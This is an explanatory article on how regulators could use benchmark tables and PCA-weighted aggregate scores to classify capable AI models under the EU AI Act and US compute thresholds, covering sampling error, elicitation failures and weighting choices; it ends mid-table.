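# Benchmark Tables and Aggregate Capability Scores for AI Regulation: Who Maintains Them, How They Are Weighted and How Often They Are Updated

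## Why would a regulator need a table of AI benchmark scores?

Some AI laws apply only to the most capable models, or apply to them more strictly. An authority that enforces such a law must identify those models. One way is to keep a table of models and their scores on standard tests, combine each model's scores into a single number, and apply the legal duty to every model whose number reaches a threshold. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States classifies models this way, though the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains most of the legal provisions needed to do so.

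### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU, for instance, has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark score. An aggregate score is one number per model, computed from its scores on several benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025, tested freely downloadable models on six benchmarks and ranked them by the plain average. A benchmark's weight is how much a change in its score moves the aggregate, and a plain average gives every benchmark the same weight.

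Benchmarks become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, as when four rival models all get 87 or 88% on the same exam. It is contaminated when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, for example because a developer's web crawler picked up a page with the answer key. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Hugging Face ran into both problems and replaced all six of its tests in June 2024.

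For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it compared the model in a technical report with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The average and the rounded compute figures are calculated from the two companies' published numbers.

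| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Plain average | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 90.2 | 79.3 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.6 | 51.1 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

On MMLU the two models tie, because that test was already close to saturation. The whole gap of eight points in the average comes from the other two tests. A regulator who put all the weight on MMLU would call the models equal, and one who put it all on MATH-500 would find them 16 points apart. (By late 2025 the leading models had passed 90% on GPQA Diamond as well, so even this table would not separate today's best models.)

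### Why the law began with compute

The last column of the table shows training compute, the measure lawmakers chose. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

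The EU set its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations, and American rules settled on 10^26. One advantage of using compute is that developers know the figure before the model exists, since a large training run needs hardware booked well in advance. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large training run starts, according to its FAQ on the Act, whereas a benchmark can only score a model after training. Compute is also fairly easy to calculate, either from the model's architecture, as above, or from the hardware and the time it ran. Reaching 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), so the threshold keeps most universities and small firms out of scope.

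*Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It describes the compute threshold as an initial one that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks.

Training compute has since become a worse approximation of ability. In the table above, Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 but has a lower average score, and a threshold of 10^25 covers only the Llama model. This is a single pair of models, and DeepSeek published the scores itself, but the result is what one would expect if training methods keep improving and the same ability takes less compute each year.

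Two features of the EU's compute count widen the gap. Under the European Commission's guidance, a developer who trains a model on non-public synthetic data (text written by another model) must count the compute used to generate that data, but not the compute used to train the model that wrote it. A small model can therefore gain some of a very large model's ability by training on its output, while the large model's training compute is left out of the small model's total. The count also stops at deployment, so it omits the compute a model uses to answer questions. Since late 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models compute for longer at that stage.

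The EU's fixed compute threshold is outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to cross it within months. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the training compute of today's leading models at about 10^27 operations, which is a hundred times the EU threshold.

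So the compute threshold covers models that are far from the frontier, and it can also miss efficient models that are at the frontier. The Commission could exclude the weaker models by raising the threshold, but then more of the efficient, highly capable models could fall below it. Compute is still useful as an early warning, because it is the only one of these measures available before training. To identify the most capable finished models, though, somebody has to test them.

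### What the AI Act provides

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and puts extra duties on providers of those "with systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The extra duties depend on the definition of "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64), which covers capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...".

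Article 51, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, turns the definition into a classification:

- Under paragraph 1(a), a model belongs to the class if suitable technical methods, among them "indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities.
- Under paragraph 1(b), it also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists, and it must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.
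- Paragraph 2 presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.
- Paragraph 3 says the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend these thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when the thresholds need it to reflect the state of the art. (A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission makes under powers given to it in the main law.)

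Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the model's number of parameters; the quality or size of its training data; its training compute; its kinds of input and output; benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use; its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU; and its number of registered end users. Benchmarks therefore fall under one of the seven criteria on this route, and the Annex doesn't say how to weight them.

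Article 52 sets out the procedure (European Commission, *Article 52*). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, on classifying models and helps it develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks.

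The legal test is capability, and compute only creates a presumption about it. In practice, though, compute has been the main test. The European Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it unless it has designated their model. Evidence about capability is used when a provider above the threshold tries to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and when the Commission wants to designate a model below the threshold.

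Both of those are comparisons. "Most advanced" is a relative term, so nobody can apply it by looking at one model alone. The European Commission, in another set of questions and answers, ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the answer also changes with the date. To decide whether a model qualifies, an official needs a table showing which models currently lead, how they and the candidate scored on the same tests, and when they were tested. The definition already partly assumes such a table, since it refers to capabilities "recorded" in the leading models and somebody has to keep that record.

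The definition still leaves a lot open. If a model had to match the single best one, the class would rarely have more than one or two members. The plural "models" suggests a group, but the Act does not specify its size or how far behind the leader a member may be. A research proposal for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, suggests settling this by combining benchmark scores through principal component analysis. It is one of six external studies on general-purpose models that the Centre released in October 2025.

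The European Commission guidance also affects what such a table would contain, because it treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever name it sells under. Leaderboards usually list each release separately, and list the same release again at different settings. A regulator would have to trace each release back to its training run, sometimes with non-public information, and then decide which version's score counts for the family. Under the guidance, safeguards generally do not take a model out of the class. A model that refuses dangerous requests because of added filters still has whatever ability it had without them, so the scores should measure that ability.

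### Where the EU rules stand in December 2026

Classification has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. No other body has that power (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. So far it has mostly asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

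The European Parliament and Council amended the Act that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

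The threshold is still 10^25. No delegated act has appeared that changes it or adds benchmarks, although Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models. By October 2026 it had also not asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the service keeps up to date.

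According to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the scientific panel has 60 independent members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The AI Office also took on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. Some critics think the Office still lacks a way to check what providers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Their complaint applies as much to a table of scores as to a compute threshold, if the scores come from the developers.

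### How American rules define the models they cover

American rules have continued to use training compute, rather than benchmark scores, to decide which models they cover. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, counts later fine-tuning toward it, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether the act's definitions need to change. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also starts from 10^26 operations.

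The same argument is now being made about federal legislation. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it would impose costs on smaller developers that large laboratories could absorb more easily, EconoTimes reported. He objects to how far the threshold is below the leading models. A benchmark threshold that was never updated would attract the same objection after a year or two, as ordinary models passed it. With a current table of scores, officials could at least see how far the threshold had fallen behind.

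Some definitions avoid a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition adjusts automatically as models improve, but it requires even more record-keeping than the EU definition, because the authority needs last year's best scores on a scale that allows comparison with today's.

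### What a table could be for

An authority could put one table to several uses, and the errors it can live with differ between them.

Scores used to classify models need to be accurate near the threshold, but accuracy matters much less elsewhere. Two models that clear the threshold by 20 points are classified the same way, whichever is better. A small error on a model close to the threshold can impose duties on a company that should not have them or exempt one that should. For example, if the threshold is 70 and measured scores fall within 3 points of the true value 95% of the time, a model that scores 69 could easily have a true score on either side. The company may contest the classification, so the regulator also needs to be able to show how it arrived at the score.

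A regulator can also use scores to decide which models to test more deeply, and noisy scores that could not support a legal classification may be good enough for this. A high score leads only to a closer examination, perhaps of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a false alarm wastes some testers' time. A miss is worse because nobody looks at the model again, so it makes sense to set the trigger below the level that worries the authority. With the error just described, and errors equally likely in both directions, a trigger at 67 would miss a model whose true score is 70 only about once in 40 times, but it would also lead to some unnecessary examinations of models in the high 60s.

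Tracking the pace of progress requires a consistent scale. An error on a single model hardly affects a trend across dozens, and neither does a constant bias. But if testers find better prompts and tools for drawing out what models can do, and every score measured from then on rises by five points, the trend line will show a jump in ability that did not happen. Classification could still work after such a shift if the authority sets its threshold at the score of an existing reference model and retests that model along with the others. The AI Office already has an interest in tracking progress. In November 2026 it gave the Act's advisory forum a stocktaking of technological developments that covered capabilities and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk.

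Public purchasing differs from the other uses because a buyer cares more about one job than about general ability. A health ministry that wants software to summarise patient records would learn more from scores on individual benchmarks than from an average based largely on competition mathematics. The aggregate might still help it decide how much scrutiny to ask for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write independent safety audits of frontier developers into their purchasing rules, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence, and a table could show which suppliers' models fall within that group. A wrong entry would lead the ministry to require an unnecessary audit or miss a necessary one, which it could correct in the next contract.

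## How would a regulator turn benchmark scores into a legal classification?

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method and tried it on real data. Their threshold is the aggregate score of an existing reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

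The proposal was written for the Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. It also leaves open whether its method is a suitable technical tool under Article 51. The Commission would have to decide that before it could classify a model by such a score.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that researchers generally accept. Signs of acceptance include more than 100 citations, or regular use by developers to compare leading models. Each benchmark should measure general ability or add a skill that the others leave out, because a set of only mathematics tests would measure only mathematical ability. None should be saturated. If developers are to test their own models, all the questions must be public and easy to run, though the regulator may keep some hidden questions as a check. As a rough guide, a benchmark should require no more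 than $1,000 in access fees and no more than three days of one skilled person's time.

They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question.
- GPQA-diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions.
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels in a collection of competition mathematics problems.
- HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.
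- SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software. They suggest using 50 of its 500 tasks to save money.
- MLE-bench, in its "lite" version, which sets machine-learning engineering tasks.

Only the last two test a model as an agent, meaning that it uses tools and works through many steps alone. The worked example leaves both out, so its scores reflect short programs and answers to questions. But Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

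The proposal also specifies how testers should ask the questions. They have the model reason in writing before it answers, give it no worked examples, and run it at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in its answers. They run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the other three question sets.

### From four scores to one number

The regulator next needs a table of models that runs from weak to strong. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models and filled a few gaps with estimates. These seven rows come from their table, where 0.735 means 73.5% correct:

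| Model (developer) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Aggregate score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 | 8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 | 9 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 | 10 |
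| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7b (Meta) | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | −1.752 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 | 31 |

The calculation begins by standardising each column. For each benchmark, the regulator takes the mean score m of all 33 models and the standard deviation s, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. A raw score x becomes

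z = (x − m) / s

A model with z = 1 on a benchmark is one standard deviation better than average. Standardising scores this way lets the regulator combine benchmarks with different units, such as a percentage and a chess-style rating.

The regulator then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the standardised table. With only two benchmarks, each model can be drawn as a point on a graph. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the direction of the cloud's long axis, which is the first principal component, and a model's aggregate score is its position along that axis. With four benchmarks, PCA does the same in four dimensions by finding the weights w₁ to w₄ that make the aggregate score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because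 otherwise making all the weights bigger would increase the variation.

Hobbhahn and colleagues took this idea from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 publicly available models. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first component as "general capability" because it was a weighted average of all their benchmarks. It also rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within each family of models.

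Because the means and standard deviations stay fixed once the regulator has computed them, the whole procedure reduces to a formula for raw scores. The weight on each raw score is w/s, and the means go into a single constant:

Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here, a is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, b its score on GPQA-diamond, c its score on MATH-level-5 and d its score on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1.

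A developer can put its own four scores into this formula and get an answer in a minute. The constant makes the average model in the table score zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight, but PCA did not find it much more informative than the others. As shares of the total, the weights on the standardised scores are almost equal: 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 0.233 for HumanEval. The difference comes from dividing by s. The published weights imply a standard deviation of about 15 points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval, so a one-point gain on GPQA-diamond is more unusual and counts for more. (Whether weights derived this way are the right ones for a law is a separate question.)

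The first component explains 69% of the variance in the 33-model table, the second 18% and the third 6%. With four benchmarks and nearly equal weights, 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.6 between any two benchmarks. Models' results are therefore largely consistent across benchmarks, but a single score still leaves out nearly a third of the variation. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in their data, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of recent frontier models. Faulty rows in the 33-model table may partly explain its lower figure.

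A single score leaves out some real differences in skill, so two models with the same aggregate score can have quite different abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis by Burnham in which the second component corresponded to strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

### Setting the threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as their reference model, a choice they called arbitrary. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. The formula works with any reference model, and in practice the authority would choose one on legal, policy and risk grounds.

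For GPT-4o, the formula gives

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.977

and for Mistral Large

2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25 = 0.926

The study reports 0.993 and 0.942. The small differences come from rounding in the printed weights, and the gap between the two models is 0.051 in both sets of scores. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the threshold, while Mistral Large, in tenth place, falls below it.

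Mistral Large beats GPT-4o by 8 points on MATH-level-5 and trails it by 2 to 4 points on each of the other three benchmarks. To close the overall gap through GPQA-diamond alone, it would need to score 0.051 / 3.27 = 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points, higher on that test. That is slightly more than three of the test's 198 questions, so four more correct answers would take Mistral Large over the threshold.

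Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version, which they recommend if the authority wants a wide audience to understand the method. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights come either from PCA, which makes them close to 0.25 each, or from the authority's own view of which benchmarks matter most. With equal weights, GPT-4o scores 0.638 and Mistral Large 0.635, and the same nine models reach the threshold. A company could check this version much more easily. It still doesn't help with close cases, since the two models are now only about 0.003 apart.

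### The three-step test

Testing every model on every benchmark would waste money on models that are plainly not among the most advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest testing in three steps, with cut-offs that they call illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Testing stops for models below 40% and 45% respectively.
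3. Run the remaining benchmarks, including the costly agent tasks, and compute the aggregate score.

It is unclear whether a model has to fail one test or both in step 2, though the study's summary suggests that one is enough. On that reading, step 1 rules out 19 of the 33 models in the table, and step 2 rules out three more (Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3.1). The remaining 11 would need the expensive agent tests. They include all nine models at or above the threshold, so with these data the shortcut avoids two-thirds of the agent testing without changing any classification.

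The shortcut adds new sources of error. At the first two steps, unlike in the aggregate, a strong result on one test cannot make up for a weak result on another, so a model that was outstanding at software but mediocre at exam questions would never reach the software tests. The cut-offs are also close to the reference model's scores. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, and a model with exactly that ability would score below 40% in roughly one run out of eight on a test of this size, which would end the process.

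### How precise is a score near the threshold?

The size of the sampling error follows from the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its creators could have used. A model that happens to get a favourable selection will score above its true ability. If every answer is simply right or wrong, and a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

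√( p(1 − p) / n )

For Mistral Large on GPQA-diamond, the standard error is √(0.419 × 0.581 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends almost two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 35% to 49%. Mistral Large is 1.6 points from the threshold, which is less than half a standard error.

After weighting, an error of 3.5 points on GPQA-diamond moves the aggregate score by about 0.115, more than twice the gap of 0.051. The error on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, moves it by about 0.053. Even if the other two scores were exact, the aggregate would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 either way. Three models in the table are within that distance of GPT-4o's score (Qwen2.5-72B above it, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini below), so a regulator could not reliably tell from this evidence which side of the threshold any of them belongs on.

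Repeating the test reduces the error that comes from a model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again, but not the error that comes from the selection of questions. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging K runs leaves (1 + 2/K)/3 of the original variance. The three runs that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend would then cut a standard error of 3.5 points to about 2.6, and unlimited runs would still leave about 2.0. To bring the 95% margin on a single run down to 1.6 points, a regulator would need about 3,800 questions of this kind, some 19 times as many as GPQA-diamond has.

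If the law defined the threshold as a score on those 198 questions, their selection would arguably not matter. NIST, the US standards agency, draws the relevant distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions, while generalised accuracy is performance on all similar questions. When NIST applied both measures to 22 leading models, the error bars for generalised accuracy were wider, and it notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The AI Act defines its class by capabilities, which suggests generalised accuracy. Using benchmark accuracy would not settle the Mistral Large case either, because on the assumptions of Miller's example, the average of three runs would still have a standard error of about 1.7 points from the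 model's inconsistency alone.

Comparing the candidate with the reference model question by question is a cheaper improvement. When both models answer the same questions, a hard selection lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels out. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If each standard error is 3.5 points and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, against 5.0 if the tester ignores the pairing. GPT-4o and Mistral Large differ by 2.0 points on GPQA-diamond, so even this test could not tell them apart. But it costs nothing extra, provided that the regulator keeps every model's answers to individual questions as well as its total.

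For the cases that remain, the regulator needs a rule for handling uncertain scores. It could treat a band around the threshold as undecided and order more tests for models inside it. Or it could classify a model only when the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, which protects companies from false positives but lets more of the advanced models escape classification. The proposal contains no such rule. The regulator would only compare the score with the threshold, so a model at 0.942 would not be classified.

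### What the robustness tests measured

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the data. They altered the table in several ways, recomputed the ranking each time, and compared it with the original using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep the same order minus the share whose order reverses. With 33 models, there are 528 pairs. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

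| Change to the table | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 5 points | 0.913 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 10 points | 0.721 or 0.818 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.993 |
| 20 models removed | 0.978 |
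| 30 models removed | 0.813 |

(Of the two values for the largest noise, only 0.818 corresponds to a whole number of reversed pairs among 33 models, so the other is probably a leftover from an earlier draft.)

These high values show that the overall order hardly depends on which models are in the table, and only moderately on which benchmarks are. This is expected when the benchmarks agree with each other, because almost any reasonable set of weights then produces a similar ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but in the annex they call the tests preliminary and say that a more rigorous analysis would be needed.

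The more cautious statement is the right one for a legal classification, because a regulator cares about the few models near the threshold. Kendall's tau counts every pair of models equally, and most of the 528 pairs are far apart. No plausible noise will put Llama-2-7b above o3-mini, and every such pair pushes tau towards 1. At the smallest noise level, a tau of 0.966 means that nine pairs changed places, and nearly all of them must have been close neighbours, as GPT-4o and Mistral Large are.

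The published formula can be used to estimate how often noise would change a model's classification. Random noise of 2.5 points on each of the four benchmarks gives the aggregate score a standard deviation of about 0.13. With the threshold fixed at 0.993, Mistral Large would score above it about 35% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B would fall below it about 19% of the time, even though tau stays near 0.97. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their noise levels as big, but 2.5 points is less than the ordinary sampling error of a single GPQA-diamond run.

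Removing a benchmark has a similar effect. GPT-4o leads Mistral Large on three of the four tests, but its total lead is small. If the other weights stay the same, dropping any one of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval puts Mistral Large ahead. A more useful robustness test would show how many models change class, and which ones.

### When the test run fails

The biggest errors in the table have causes other than sampling. DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of 33, below Llama-2-7b, although it was among the strongest models in the world when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that the model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes long chains of thought before it answers, and a limit on output length cut it off. This is a failure of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to draw out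 a model's best performance.

The table lists the model at 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 84.0% and 71.5%, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. With DeepSeek's two figures in the formula, the model would reach GPT-4o's threshold even if it scored only 40% on each of the other two benchmarks. With 90% on both, its aggregate score would be about 3.1, level with the top model in the table. In the three-step test, the faulty MMLU-Pro result would have ended the process at step 1, so nobody would have run the later tests that might have exposed the mistake.

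Other experiments confirm that output limits can lower scores this much. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 62.4% on four benchmarks with its normal limit and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which 93% of its answers reached. Much higher limits can still affect scores. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, raising the limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens added 3.2 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score, while two OpenAI models never reached the lower limit. The same limit therefore affects models differently. The settings that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for the question-and-answer benchmarks do not specify an output limit, even though the output limit caused their worst error.

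The company that hosts a model can also lower its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several freely downloadable models on GPQA-diamond through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers. Others applied lower output limits than they advertised, or rejected requests when traffic was heavy. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving newer models, which are the ones a regulator most needs to classify. By comparison, changing the prompt and temperature for one model produced average scores between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

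Adding agent benchmarks to the formula would introduce another source of error. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes its actions to a computer. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify a modest standard set of tools, arguing that the regulator only needs to know how models compare. That is fair if every model gains equally from a better scaffold, but Epoch AI found that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

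Poor elicitation of the reference model affects how other models are classified. The table gives GPT-4o 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, whereas DeepSeek's researchers measured 49.9% for the May 2024 version. The table doesn't say which version it used, so the two tests may have used slightly different models. If 49.9% were correct, GPT-4o's aggregate score would rise by about 0.20, to 1.19, and Qwen2.5-72B would fall below the threshold without any change in its own results. A regulator should therefore test the reference model more thoroughly than any other.

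### Errors that raise a score

Other errors in the table make scores too high. Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, the third-highest score in the column and just above OpenAI's o1-preview. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported 2.5% for the 7B model on the full MATH benchmark, which includes the easier levels. Llama-3-8b's score on MATH-level-5 also looks suspicious, at 47.7% against 25.5% for the much larger Llama-3-70b.

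Estimated values cause a related problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they filled in a small number of missing entries with a PCA-based method, but they don't mark which ones. Both Llama 2 models score 0.393 on GPQA-diamond, which is also the average of the other 31 models to three decimal places. These two entries are almost certainly estimates, and they give two weak models an average score on graduate-level science. Ruan and colleagues used the same technique for less than 1% of their data, where it could do little harm. In a regulatory table, estimated scores should be labeled, and no company should be classified based on one.

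A faulty row can also affect other models, because the regulator computes the weights from the whole table. PCA uses squared distances from the average, so extreme rows have a large influence. The bottom three rows, Llama-2-13b (zeros on three of the four benchmarks), QwQ-32B-Preview (less than 3% on three of them) and DeepSeek-R1, account for about 38% of the variation along the first component. That component is supposed to represent general capability, but it partly represents whether the test run worked. The row-removal tests suggest that this has little effect on the overall order, but small changes in the weights can reverse a gap of 0.051.

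Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the table as a mock example with "many known failures" and say that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous. They add that nobody has fully demonstrated how to interpret the PCA score, and that the number and meaning of the components can change with the models and benchmarks in the table. They say that any policy based on the method should allow the authority to replace the method when better techniques appear.

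### Catching a bad result

Several of the errors were easy to detect. GPQA-diamond offers four answers per question, so random guessing earns about 25%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1%, QwQ-32B-Preview 1.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.6%. A score so far below chance usually means the model gave no answer the marking software could read. A regulator could flag such scores automatically. It could also flag any model that does well on one benchmark and gets almost nothing on the rest, such as QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 80.5% on HumanEval.

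Smaller failures need closer inspection. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises testers to read transcripts, especially of failed runs. It also advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. This comparison, which would have revealed the DeepSeek-R1 error at once, is a good check for GPQA-diamond because Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores generally match independent runs.

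More questions and more runs reduce sampling error, but they cannot fix elicitation failures, which recur each time the test is run the same way. Sampling error is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, whereas elicitation failures nearly always lower it, so they tend to remove advanced models from the class. A company can be expected to challenge a result that wrongly puts its model above the threshold but has little reason to challenge one that wrongly puts it below, so the regulator has to look for false low scores itself.

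## How should the weights be chosen?

Even if every score in the table were exact, the choice of weights could change which models the law covers. The simplified version of the Joint Research Centre proposal takes a weighted average of the raw scores and sets the threshold at GPT-4o's result. Here is that calculation with equal weights, and then with one benchmark at 0.4 and the other three at 0.2:

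| Benchmark with extra weight | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Qwen2.5-72B | Models at or above the threshold |
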